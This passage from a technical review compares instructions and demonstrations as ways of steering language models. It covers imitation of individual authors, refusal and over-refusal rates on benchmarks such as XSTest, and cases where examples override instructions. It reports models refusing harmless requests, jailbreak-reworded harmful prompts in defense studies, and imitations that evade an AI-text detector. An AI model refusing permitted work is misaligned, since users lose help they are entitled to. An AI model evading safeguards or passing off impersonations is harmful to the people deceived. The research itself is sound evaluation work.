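The instruction worked better than the demonstrations on every model. Adding demonstrations to it helped a little on GPT-3.5 and Ernie but not at all on GPT-4. On this scale, the interaction is +0.02 for GPT-3.5, −0.09 for GPT-4 and −0.12 for Ernie. Without the instruction, seven demonstrations were needed to do better than the instruction on GPT-3.5 and nine on Ernie. On GPT-4, even eleven were not enough.

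The instruction had an advantage because the researchers wrote several candidates and kept the one that did best on separate data, partly by the same quality score. They did not tune the demonstrations this way. However, the scoring model was trained partly on the dialogue dataset that supplied the demonstrations, so it should favour replies that resemble them. Its ratings also correlated with the researchers' own at only 0.38, while the researchers agreed with one another at 0.58. The small differences in the table are therefore doubtful, but the gap of 0.24 on GPT-4 is harder to dismiss.

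Pu and colleagues also tried choosing demonstrations whose conversations resembled the current one. This worked about as well as choosing at random, though random choice gave more varied replies. A third method showed the model the same conversation five times, each time with a different expert's next line. It gave the lowest quality of the three methods on every model. On GPT-3.5 it scored 0.094, worse than using no demonstrations.

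The researchers corrupted the demonstrations in several ways to find out what the models learned from them. Replacing each final reply with an unrelated one lowered quality by 0.075 on Ernie and 0.035 on GPT-4. Shuffling the words within each turn lowered it by 0.054 and 0.034, respectively. Shuffling the order of the turns made no significant difference on either model. GPT-3.5's quality barely fell with any of these changes, but the demonstrations had improved it only a little.

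Even with the demonstrations' words and turns both shuffled, Ernie scored 0.445 and retained about 70% of their benefit, while GPT-4 retained less than a quarter. Pu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from the distribution of words in scrambled text. But scrambling doesn't change a turn's length, so some of the remaining benefit may have come from showing the model how much to write.

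### Imitating real authors

Imitating private individuals is a stricter test of style, since a model is unlikely to know much about them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used writing by 400 people. Each model was given a summary of a text by one of these people and asked to write a new version, with either no samples or five samples of that person's writing. The prompt did not describe the person's style.

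A classifier trained on the authors' real texts then predicted the author of each new text. For texts written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better models, the table shows how often the classifier's top five predictions included the right author.

| Genre | No samples | Five samples | Author's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Online forums | 19% | 36% | 90% |
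| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |

Samples helped in every genre, but on forums and blogs the imitations remained far from the authors' writing. Samples also made GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, more likely to class the text as human. It classed 54% of Gemini's emails as human with samples and 2% without. For GPT-4o's blog posts the figure stayed below 1% either way, which may reflect how the detector works more than the style of the posts.

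Wang and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 samples, and the scores changed very little, so two samples gave most of the benefit. They did not report a result for one sample. Pu and colleagues' scores, by contrast, generally rose as they added demonstrations, up to eleven, perhaps because each dialogue introduced a new character and situation.

Zeng and Nini tested whether a description adds anything to samples. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite a text in that person's style. The simplest prompt contained only the samples and one sentence of instruction. A second prompt had the model first use the samples to write a checklist of the author's habits, such as preferred words and punctuation. A third included a checklist that the researchers had prepared, and a fourth had the model draft several plans and vote on them.

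Six authorship verification methods, which estimate whether two texts have the same author, rejected most of the imitations. None of the more elaborate prompts consistently outperformed the single-sentence prompt. The task may have made imitation harder, because a rewritten text can keep some of the original writer's phrasing.

The imitations also had a more varied vocabulary than the real authors' texts. People repeat favourite words and phrases, which helps others recognise their writing. A model that avoids repetition loses this cue even if it gets the punctuation right.

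The problem persisted in newer models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their especially consistent styles. They gave the model three reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. In a simple prompt, they told the model to learn the style. In a guided prompt, they told it to pay attention to sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and not to copy.

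The researchers measured the distance between each new review and the samples with LUAR, a model trained to place texts by the same author close together. On average, two reviews by the same person are 0.20 apart, and two by different people are 0.37 apart. The table also shows how many sentences in the new reviews exactly matched a sentence in the samples.

| Model | Distance, simple / guided | Exact matches, simple / guided |
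|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 / 0.30 | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 11 / 17 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.47 / 0.45 | 13 / 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 2 / 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 34 / 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 / 0.53 | 38 / 2 |

With the same-author threshold set at a distance of 0.26, Gemini succeeded in 29% of reviews with the simple prompt and 36% with the guided one. No other model exceeded 3%. Gemini's lead came largely from copying whole sentences. Grok did worse with the guided prompt, but the other models' distances changed very little, in line with Zeng and Nini's result.

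Reviewers whose samples were more alike were easier to imitate, with a rank correlation of 0.66 on Gemini and 0.51 on Claude. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, since any new text will on average be further from samples that are spread out. Reviewers who wrote more distinctively than others were not reliably easier or harder to imitate. The correlation is a reason to prefer samples in which the author writes consistently.

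Together, these studies suggest that samples do help a model imitate a private individual and that adding a description helps little more. They don't show how well a description would work alone. An experimenter could easily test this with Zeng and Nini's checklists, by giving a model only the samples, only the checklist drawn from them, or both. That would be a fairly well-matched comparison.

All three studies relied on automatic measures. Gupta and Ishihara point out that a text that fails authorship verification can still deceive a reader. A company that wants its assistant to sound like its founder mainly needs colleagues and customers to recognise the voice. To test this, it could mix the assistant's replies with messages the founder wrote and ask people who know the founder to pick out the imitations.

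### Copying the topic

The news articles show how easily a classifier can mistake topic for style. When the model wrote from only a summary, with no writing samples, the classifier still put the right journalist among its top five guesses 88% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among 50 authors. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, so the summary alone could point to the right one.

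Wang and colleagues' verification model had the same problem. It accepted 86% of Gemini's emails as the right author's work when Gemini had been given no samples, so only the improvement over the "neither" condition can count as evidence of style.

Giving the model samples on the same topic as the new text lowered top-five accuracy on emails from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. A separate measure, based on features such as word categories and syntax, fell only from 72% to 70%. The researchers suggest that samples on one topic show less of an author's range, but this would not explain why one measure fell so much more than the other.

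One way to test for copied topics is to give every author the same content. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one source text for all the authors in a collection, so differences in topic between authors could not affect the scores. For half of their verification methods, they also replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, leaving the function words and punctuation. For Ruth, the experimenter could replace her messages with a colleague's about the same garage, lease and gate. If the replies still score as Ruth's, the scores reflect the topics rather than her style.

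### Copying the wording

Exact matches miss sentences in which the model has changed a word or two. Gupta and Ishihara therefore also compared the sets of three-word sequences in two sentences, A and B, using the Jaccard score:

J = (sequences in both A and B) / (sequences in A or B)

One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the imitation contained "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has seven three-word sequences and the second has eight. They share five, such as "is the hard", out of ten distinct sequences, so J is 0.5.

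The right benchmark for overlap is how much the author repeats themselves, rather than zero. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's reviews with three of their others, they found 58 exact matches in total. The highest Jaccard score for each person averaged 0.33. Gemini averaged more than 0.9 with either prompt. Most of the other models scored below 0.33, which suggests they missed favourite phrases that the author would have used again.

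A rule against copying can therefore remove part of the style. When the guided prompt reduced Grok's exact matches from 38 to 2, its reviews also moved further from the authors' style. That prompt contained other guidance besides the rule, so either could have caused the shift. Testing the same prompt with and without the rule would separate their effects.

Repeating demonstrations and telling a model to imitate them both encourage copying. When Pu and colleagues showed a model the same conversation many times, the expert replies started to repeat, and the model eventually copied them outright. GPT-3.5 scored higher when a prompt told it to refer to the five examples or to imitate their wording, tone and sentence structure, but it did so largely by repeating them. An experimenter should check for copying before attributing a hybrid prompt's higher score to better style.

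### Copying the length

Length affects some measures of style even when the writing is otherwise the same. A common measure of vocabulary divides the number of different words by the total number, and it tends to fall as a text gets longer because common words recur. Cisar and colleagues' numeric profiles produced shorter replies than their persona descriptions did. The shorter replies scored higher on this measure, but that may be due to their length rather than a richer vocabulary. Zeng and Nini avoided the problem by cutting all texts to the same length before measuring them.

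Matching samples by length can also change the result. When Wang and colleagues chose samples close in length to the text the model had to write, the measure based on word categories and syntax fell from 72% to 57% on forum posts. The share that GPTZero classed as human rose from 11% to 52%. A comparison therefore needs the same range of sample lengths in every condition, although these results don't establish whether the model had learned to copy length.

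To separate length from style, the experimenter can ask for a text much longer or shorter than the samples. Ruth's messages have only five or six words, so a test could ask for a handover note of 150 words. If the note reports each job with the action first and the bare result after a semicolon, the model has learned more than brevity. The experimenter should compare the model's note with a long one that Ruth wrote, because she may not write that way at length.

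## Refusal patterns: stating a rule against showing refusals

Any one of Ruth's messages shows most of her style, but a single refusal doesn't show which similar requests the assistant should answer. Suppose a bank wants its assistant to answer everything except requests for investment recommendations. A demonstration in which the assistant declines to recommend a fund doesn't show whether it may state the fund's fees.

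### Two rates and a manner

A *refusal pattern* consists of two rates and a manner of declining. R_h is the rate at which the model declines requests it should decline (the h stands for "harmful", the usual case in research). R_b is the rate of *over-refusal*, which means declining harmless requests that resemble those. The manner of declining includes whether the model gives a reason or suggests somewhere else to go.

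R_h alone would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. *SLIM* (2026) combines the two rates, in percent, into a balanced score:

S = (R_h + 100 − R_b) / 2

A model scores 50 whether it refuses everything or nothing. The formula weights both rates equally, but a bank facing a fine for bad advice might not, so it is better to report both rates alongside the score. Safety scores and over-refusal tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the models in *SSP-Bench* (2026). The Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98–99% but complied with only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions.

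*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard way to measure both rates. They wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and made 200 unsafe ones by changing the safe ones as little as possible. They also counted partial refusals, such as when a model objects to "killing time" at an airport but then suggests ways to pass it.

Refusal rates from different tests are not directly comparable. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B refused 5% of XSTest's safe questions but 67% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a larger collection.

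Scoring refusals by keyword is risky, particularly when comparing prompts. Röttger and colleagues' keyword search counted a reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry to hear". Demonstrations make the problem worse because they also teach the model how to word a refusal. If every demonstration begins with "I can't", a keyword search will catch nearly all the refusals they produce but miss some of the more varied ones that an instruction produces.

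A language model can judge the replies instead, as in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), but it makes mistakes too. GPT-4 found partial refusals in 5.6% of one model's replies to safe questions, while people found them in 21.6%. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on harmful compliance (0.36).

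### What safety instructions change

Safety instructions usually raise both rates. The table shows the share of XSTest questions that three models refused, fully or partly, with and without a system prompt about safety. The first two rows come from Röttger and colleagues, and the third comes from *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | System prompt | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
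|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta's original prompt | 30% → 60% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Guardrail prompt | 2% → 19% | 36% → 97% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | PsychoSafe prompt | 13% → 24% | 59% → 79% |

The prompt raised Mistral's balanced score from 67 to 89 but lowered Llama's from 85 to 70. Llama already refused every unsafe question, so the prompt could only lower its score.

The PsychoSafe prompt combines instructions with demonstrations. For each of five areas of risk, including self-harm and violence, it gives a strategy for declining and two examples. It also includes an instruction to treat educational questions as ordinary ones, yet over-refusal nearly doubled.

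That prompt may have made Qwen more inclined to refuse anything that sounded risky, without helping it tell safe questions from unsafe ones. Refusals rose by 19.5 percentage points on unsafe questions and 10.8 on safe ones, which suggests it did help. But in log-odds the increases were 0.93 and 0.73, so the gap between the two kinds of question grew by only 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.3. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) reports that safety reminders in the system prompt similarly increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, without necessarily separating the two any further. On Mistral the gap grew more, from 3.5 to 4.8, but the first figure is based on only four refused safe questions.

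A low R_h does not prove that a model's replies are unsafe, either. A model can answer an unsafe question by talking the user out of the idea, and a judge may not count that as a refusal. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cautions that refusal rates measure how often a model refuses and do not establish that its replies are safe.

Barmina and colleagues' system prompt changed how Qwen refused more than how often it refused. They compared it with a generic system prompt on 500 prompts from their five areas of risk. The share of refusals rose from 91% to 96%, and the share of replies that pointed the user to outside help rose from 65% to 95%. For anyone who mainly wants better refusals, this result is more encouraging than the one on XSTest.

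Instructions meant to reduce over-refusal can also backfire. Ray and Bhalani (2024), in *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, reported that a combination of prompting methods removed 92.9% of over-refusals across four models. Examples were the most effective method only on Llama 2. When Qi and colleagues reran prompts from that work on newer models, average over-refusal on three tests rose from 33% to 46% for Llama 3 and from 15% to 23% for Qwen3, and fell by only one percentage point for Gemma 2.

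### A rule applied by keyword

With Meta's system prompt, Llama 2 refused, at least in part, all 25 XSTest questions that put a dangerous phrase in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to *lexical overfitting*, in which a model reacts to a word instead of the request. The system prompt seemed to make this worse. With it, Llama 2 would not engage with any question that mentioned Hitler, though it could otherwise explain why he invaded Poland.

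The bank could run into this with a rule such as "Do not give investment advice." A model that reacts to the word "investment" would also refuse to explain how to close an investment account.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides test questions in which the words likely to trigger a refusal are marked. An experimenter can replace a marked word with a harmless synonym and see whether the model still refuses. But even a rewording that preserves the meaning can flip a refusal, a problem *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines. A fair test therefore also needs paraphrases that keep the trigger word. If refusals drop only when the trigger word is replaced, the model is probably reacting to that word.

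### Refusals as demonstrations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested instructions and demonstrations separately on the same requests. In-Context Defense, the demonstration method, puts examples of safe replies in the prompt. PriorityGoal and Self-Reminder are safety instructions. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's unsafe questions that each model failed to refuse, so lower is better.

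| Model | No defence | Demonstrations | PriorityGoal | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1 | 12.5 | 11.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 6.5 | 25.6 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 35.0 | 10.6 | 27.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5 | 26.0 | 7.5 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 18.5 |

The demonstrations made almost no difference on average, lowering the figure from 18.5% to 18.1%. With about 200 questions, none of their effects on individual models is clearly larger than chance could produce. PriorityGoal had much larger effects, cutting Phi's failures by three quarters but more than tripling Llama's. The two instructions also differed so much that neither can represent instructions in general.

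Zhang and colleagues found that, on harmless requests, in-context demonstrations usually struck a better balance than the most conservative defences, while the effects of PriorityGoal and Self-Reminder varied widely between models and datasets. The demonstrations may have done well partly because they had so little effect.

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added demonstrations to two different instructions. One gave the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant that refuses harmful requests, and the other gave it the task of responding safely and refusing such requests. The researchers tested each instruction alone, with three ordinary exchanges (one about the capital of France), and with three refusals. They took the harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and reworded them to get past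 safety training. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge considered safe, averaged over four models and the reasoning mode of one of them.

| Instruction | No examples | Three ordinary exchanges | Three refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Role | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Task | 91.1 | 84.5 | 82.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen the role instruction and weaken the task instruction. The claim about the role instruction depends on leaving out the reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B-Think, whose safe rate fell from 90.8% to 77.6% when example refusals followed that instruction. Without it, the refusals raised the average by 2.2 points. Over all four datasets, refusals lowered the safe rate by 0.9 points after the role instruction and 4.0 points after the task instruction, with a standard deviation of 5.4 in both cases.

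The example refusals did no better than the ordinary exchanges, which serve as neutral controls, so there is little sign here that the models learned anything useful from seeing requests declined. However, the instructions had already told the models to refuse, so the examples had less to add.

The study gives little evidence about how often models refuse harmless requests. It used XSTest, but its measure of over-refusal pools all 450 questions, including the 200 that a model should refuse.

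No published study appears to have measured both rates in all four basic conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not test a hybrid, Wang and colleagues did not test demonstrations without an instruction, and Barmina and colleagues did not test the two parts of their prompt separately. Most of the models in the first two studies are also small and several generations old. It is therefore unknown whether a rule or a set of example refusals draws a boundary more accurately.

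### A balanced set of six

If all six of the bank's demonstrations are refusals, they fit at least three rules equally well: refuse everything, refuse anything about investments, and refuse to recommend investments. They therefore don't indicate which rule is right. A demonstration that answers "How do I reset my PIN?" counts against only the first rule. One that answers a factual question about a fund is much more useful because it counts against the first two.

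Each refusal therefore needs a paired example in which the model complies with a request that is as similar as possible, like the pairs in XSTest. The bank's details are invented.

| User | Assistant |
|---|---|
| Should I move my savings into the Green Fund? | I can't tell you whether to do that. An adviser at your branch can go through it with you. |
| What does the Green Fund charge? | 0.4% a year of whatever you hold in it. |
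| Is this a good week to sell my shares? | I can't say whether you should sell now, but an adviser could ring you today. |
| How do I sell my shares in the app? | Open "Investments", choose the shares and tap "Sell". |
| Which bond would suit someone retiring in two years? | I can't pick one for you. I can list what each bond pays and when, or book you an adviser. |
| Should I bring my passport to open an investment account? | Yes, or your driving licence. |

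The last question begins with "Should I" and mentions investment, so a model that had learned to refuse on either cue would wrongly refuse it. The compliant replies contain no warnings, because a warning on every answer would teach a different behavior. None of the refusals states the general rule. "I can't recommend investments" would be more natural, but it would put the instruction in the demonstrations.

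That restriction may make it harder for the model to learn where the boundary lies, since reasons seem to help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared three kinds of safety example for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. After training on 1,024 examples that only stated a refusal, the model complied with 24% of XSTest's safe questions. It complied with 71% when the examples gave the reason without the refusal statement, and with 36% when they gave both. With refusal-only examples, compliance fell from 48% after 256 examples to 16% after 2,048. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a prompt with six examples may not have the same effect. It would still be worth running a second version of the set in which the refusals give their reasons, and counting that version as a hybrid.

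The instruction has to describe both sides of the boundary too:

> Do not recommend buying, selling or choosing an investment. Answer all other questions, including factual ones about investments. When you decline, be brief and offer an adviser.

A bare prohibition would not be information-matched to a set that includes compliant replies.

To test whether balance matters, the experimenter can compare this set with a set of six refusals and a set of six compliant answers, all of similar length. If the all-refusal set teaches the model to refuse in general, it should raise both R_h and R_b, while the balanced set should raise R_h and leave R_b nearly unchanged. The test questions should come in matched pairs about other products, such as pensions and foreign currency. The experimenter should shuffle the demonstrations for each pair so that refusals and answers come last equally often, because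 the model may copy the most recent one.

Three refusals out of six may also be too many. If only one customer in fifty asks for a recommendation, the set could suggest that declining is much more common than it should be. A set with one refusal and five answers would test this, though it would show less of the boundary.

### What safety training leaves to the prompt

Safety training often leaves little for a prompt to improve on plainly harmful requests. Qi and colleagues' three models handled over 99% of malicious requests safely with no system prompt. If R_h starts that high, an instruction and a set of refusals will both appear to do nothing for safety, and any difference between them will show up in R_b. An experimenter could easily mistake the tie on R_h for evidence that the two are equally good.

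Training also limits how far a prompt can reduce over-refusal. Without its safety prompt, Llama 2 still fully or partly refused 72% of the questions that put a dangerous phrase in a safe setting. For example, it would not help users beat their partner at checkers, though it did tell them how to build a weapon in Minecraft. Training for helpfulness also limits how far a prompt can increase refusals. When Qi and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!", it still answered some harmless questions.

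Barmina and colleagues show how training can replace the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 on about 7,000 requests from their five areas of risk, each paired with a supportive refusal. On held-out requests, the fine-tuned model scored 82.7 out of 100 for refusal quality with a generic system prompt and 82.0 with the detailed one. On XSTest, which covers other topics, the detailed prompt still raised the model's refusals of unsafe questions from 15% to 27%, and of safe ones from 5% to 9%. So a prompt may have no effect on behaviour that training has already fixed, but still clearly affect how the same model responds on other topics.

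A boundary like the bank's is therefore better than a set of dangerous requests for comparing the two kinds of prompt. Safety training probably covers little about fund recommendations, so R_h can start low and has room to rise. For example, Dong and colleagues' single-field assistants refused few of the questions outside their field under an ordinary system prompt.

Results from such a boundary don't apply to harmful requests, which need a separate check before anyone deploys the prompt. Demonstrations can also weaken a model's refusals.

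## Using both: when the combination helps and when it hurts

The bank would probably use its rule and its six exchanges together, assuming that two kinds of guidance are better than one. Work on function vectors gives this some support, since Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations rely on partly different components of a model. Results from whole prompts are less consistent. In one recent study, combining instructions and demonstrations worked far better than using either alone, but in another, adding examples to a detailed role prompt usually made the replies worse.

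### Pupils who have lost some of their mathematics

A trainee teacher can practise on a simulated pupil only if the pupil makes the mistakes the exercise calls for. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) therefore asked Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o to play pupils who had some mathematical skills and lacked others. Fourth-grade pupils could have or lack each of four skills (measurement, base-ten arithmetic, fractions and algebra), which gives 16 possible pupils. Fifth-grade pupils varied in three skills, which gives eight. Every pupil answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions.

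The instruction version of the prompt told the model to answer correctly where the pupil had kept the skill and to make consistent mistakes elsewhere. The example version showed correct and incorrect answers to questions from outside the test. The hybrid contained both. The score was the root mean squared error between the intended pupil and the actual answers:

RMSE = √( (1/K) · Σ (kᵢ − aᵢ)² )

K is the number of skills, kᵢ is 1 if skill i is kept and 0 if it is lost, and aᵢ is the share of questions on skill i that the model got right. A perfect match scores 0.

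One of the fourth-grade pupils had kept measurement and algebra but lost base-ten arithmetic and fractions. Playing this pupil, Claude got 85% and 79% right on the two kept skills. If it got every question on the lost skills wrong, its score would be

√( (0.15² + 0² + 0² + 0.21²) / 4 ) = 0.13

and any correct answer on a lost skill would raise it.

The prompt that combined the instruction with examples scored 0.08 in fourth grade and 0.12 in fifth, while the instruction alone and the examples alone scored between 0.46 and 0.59. Apartsin and colleagues conclude that the model needs both.

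The separate prompts did about as badly as a prompt with no control over the pupil. A pupil who gets half the questions right on every skill scores exactly 0.5 whatever the profile, and one who guesses at random averages 0.55 over the 16 fourth-grade profiles. But a model that partly followed the profile could also score about 0.5, for instance by getting everything right on two kept skills and 70% right on two lost ones. Its answers would reflect the difference between kept and lost skills, but with too few mistakes on the lost ones. Comparing accuracy on kept and lost skills would show which of these happened, but the paper's breakdown by skill concentrates on the hybrid.

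The study also doesn't quite compare instructions with demonstrations, because all three prompts listed the pupil's kept and lost skills. The example condition therefore contained part of an instruction, and no condition contained the list alone. Apartsin and colleagues do not report the number of examples or the length of the prompts, and had no filler condition. Some of the hybrid's advantage could come from a longer and more emphatic prompt, though length alone seems unlikely to cut the error from about 0.5 to 0.1.

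The averages are also puzzling. Claude followed the profiles most closely of the three models, yet its RMSE on the profile above is at least 0.13, well over the reported average of 0.08. GPT-4o still got 38% of fraction questions right when playing a pupil who was supposed to have lost fractions. That error alone gives an RMSE of at least 0.19 on half of the profiles, and so an average of at least 0.10 across all of them. The reported figure must include models or profiles that did much better, but the paper doesn't explain how it combined them. The hybrid would still lead after a correction of this size.

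Both the rule and the examples may be necessary here. Examples can show which questions a label such as "Operations and Algebraic Thinking" covers. They also make clear that the developer wants wrong answers, which a model trained to be correct may otherwise treat as a mistake. Without the rule, a mixture of right and wrong answers looks like the work of a careless pupil. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

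### A role prompt that examples made worse

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, found the opposite for role-play. They mainly wanted to compress system prompts, and tested examples to decide whether to include them. They used 95 English-speaking characters from RoleLLM. The system prompts averaged about 337 tokens. Each one named and described the character, told the model to imitate the character's way of speaking, and forbade it to reveal that it was an AI. The hybrid prompt added examples to this one.

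GPT-4o then compared each reply with one that GPT-4 had written earlier. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the tested model won, with those from a second judge, a Qwen model, in brackets.

| Model | No system prompt | Role prompt | Role prompt and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.7 (19.6) | 47.6 (49.3) | 47.1 (49.5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 (47.1) | 65.4 (74.2) | 53.7 (57.6) |
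| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4 (57.8) | 69.3 (84.0) | 65.5 (81.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8 (46.3) | 94.5 (98.3) | 76.2 (86.1) |

Adding examples lowered the score in seven of eight cases, and the average change across all eight was a drop of about 8 percentage points. Qwen3-4B already won nearly every comparison with the role prompt alone, so examples had little room to help. But that doesn't explain why its score fell 18 points when they were added, or why the score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which had plenty of room to improve, fell 12.

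Dong and colleagues do not say how many examples they added or where these came from, which makes the loss hard to interpret. Lines from a film script tend to be short, for example, and a judge might prefer a longer, more theatrical reply. Wang, Peng and colleagues got much better rankings in their 2023 work on RoleLLM by adding dialogue to a description, but they picked exchanges that resembled each question and tested an older GPT model. Neither study tested examples without a description, so neither can show how the two interact.

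The choice of measure may matter as much as the choice of examples. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues measured how well a model predicted Harry Potter's next line in conversations from the novels. They used *perplexity*, which is lower when the model assigns the real line a higher probability. It fell from 36.1 with no example to 27.7 with one and 26.1 with two. Even if the model learns nothing new about Harry, a single example shows it roughly how long a line of dialogue is and how the dataset formats it. This makes the real line more probable, which lowers perplexity but doesn't count towards a win rate.

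### When the instruction and the demonstrations disagree

When a developer's examples contradict the instruction, it is usually by accident. One of the strict reviewer's eight replies might include a compliment, and in a long conversation the model's own lapses become examples. Experiments that create such conflicts deliberately show how well a model keeps following an instruction when examples contradict it.

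Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave 13 models an instruction at the start of a conversation, followed by up to 50 prewritten assistant turns that contradicted it. Some instructions called for a fixed phrase, such as always answering "USA", while the prewritten replies all said "EU". Others called for full replies of a certain kind. One asked for a casual persona that used emoji, while the prewritten replies were formal and academic. The researchers then asked a new question and recorded whether the model's reply followed the instruction or the pattern.

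The table shows results for eight of the models. Each percentage is an average across twelve settings, which differ in the number of contrary turns (from 1 to 50). The last column gives the smallest of these numbers at which the model followed the instruction in at most half of its full replies.

| Model | Fixed phrase: instruction followed | Full replies: instruction followed | Contrary turns to reach 50%, full replies |
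|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 38% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% | 1 |

(The paper gives 17% for GPT-5.2 with fixed phrases in another comparison.) So with a handful of contrary demonstrations, some models usually follow the instruction and others usually follow the demonstrations. With 50, nearly all of them follow the demonstrations. A model's score on a benchmark of scientific reasoning did not reliably predict which group it fell into.

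Most models followed the instruction better when they had to write full replies. Camassa and Shiller tested why on three models. When the models had to classify each question in one word, they followed the instruction about as well as they did with fixed phrases, even though they had to read the question. When they had to write a few sentences of facts on an unrelated topic, they followed it at least as well as they did with full tasks. Varied wording therefore seems to help models keep following the instruction, perhaps because there is no single string to copy. Personas and writing styles naturally produce varied wording, but a refusal pattern may not if the assistant always declines in the same words.

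Reasoning before the reply also helped, raising GPT-5.2's rate on full replies from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. But Hermes-4 sometimes concluded in its reasoning that it should follow the instruction, then gave the pattern's answer anyway. Models' predictions of their own behaviour were not accurate enough to replace testing. With fixed phrases, they predicted that they would follow the instruction 14% of the time but did so 27% of the time.

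Some models' compliance depended heavily on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions that agreed with its training, such as instructions to say that the earth is round or that it loves being helpful. When the instruction and the pattern were swapped, it followed only 6%. An experimenter who tested only the first version would conclude that Opus follows instructions under almost any pressure.

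The belief-updating formula may explain why the crossover points differ so much. If each contrary turn counts against the instruction as much as a supporting one would count for it, the term for the demonstrations is subtracted instead of added. With the values from the earlier invented example, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, it takes 4 contrary turns to cancel an instruction that starts at log-odds of 2, 16 to cancel one that starts at 4, and 36 to cancel one that starts at 6. Moderate differences in the starting point thus produce very large differences in the number of turns. Camassa and Shiller did not fit this formula, and their averages pool several tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

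The demonstrations had an advantage in these conflicts. The instruction appeared once, in the first user message, and got further from the test question with each turn, while the demonstrations accumulated up to the question. The user also never objected to the contrary replies, which could suggest acceptance. Putting the instruction in the system message doesn't remove the problem, at least for formatting rules. In *IHEval* (2025), the score for following such rules in the system message fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the earlier conversation conflicted with them.

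A single example that contradicts an instruction can be enough to weaken it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs of words. For example, after being told that "letter" meant "mouse", the model had to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. On average, the instruction raised the probability of the newly correct word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. They then put one sentence between the instruction and the test.

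| Instruction | Sentence after it | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reverses the instruction |
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reverses the instruction |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakens the instruction |

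The sentence about the letter had almost no effect alone, but it overturned an opposing explicit instruction. These effects are not additive on any scale, so an experimenter could not have predicted the combined result from the separate conditions. The sentence also added almost nothing to an agreeing instruction, although at 59% there was still room for improvement.

Goworek and Dubossarsky tested one model on word meanings, a task very different from adopting a persona. If dispositions show the same asymmetry, a developer with eight demonstrations would gain more from finding the one that breaks the rule than from adding another.

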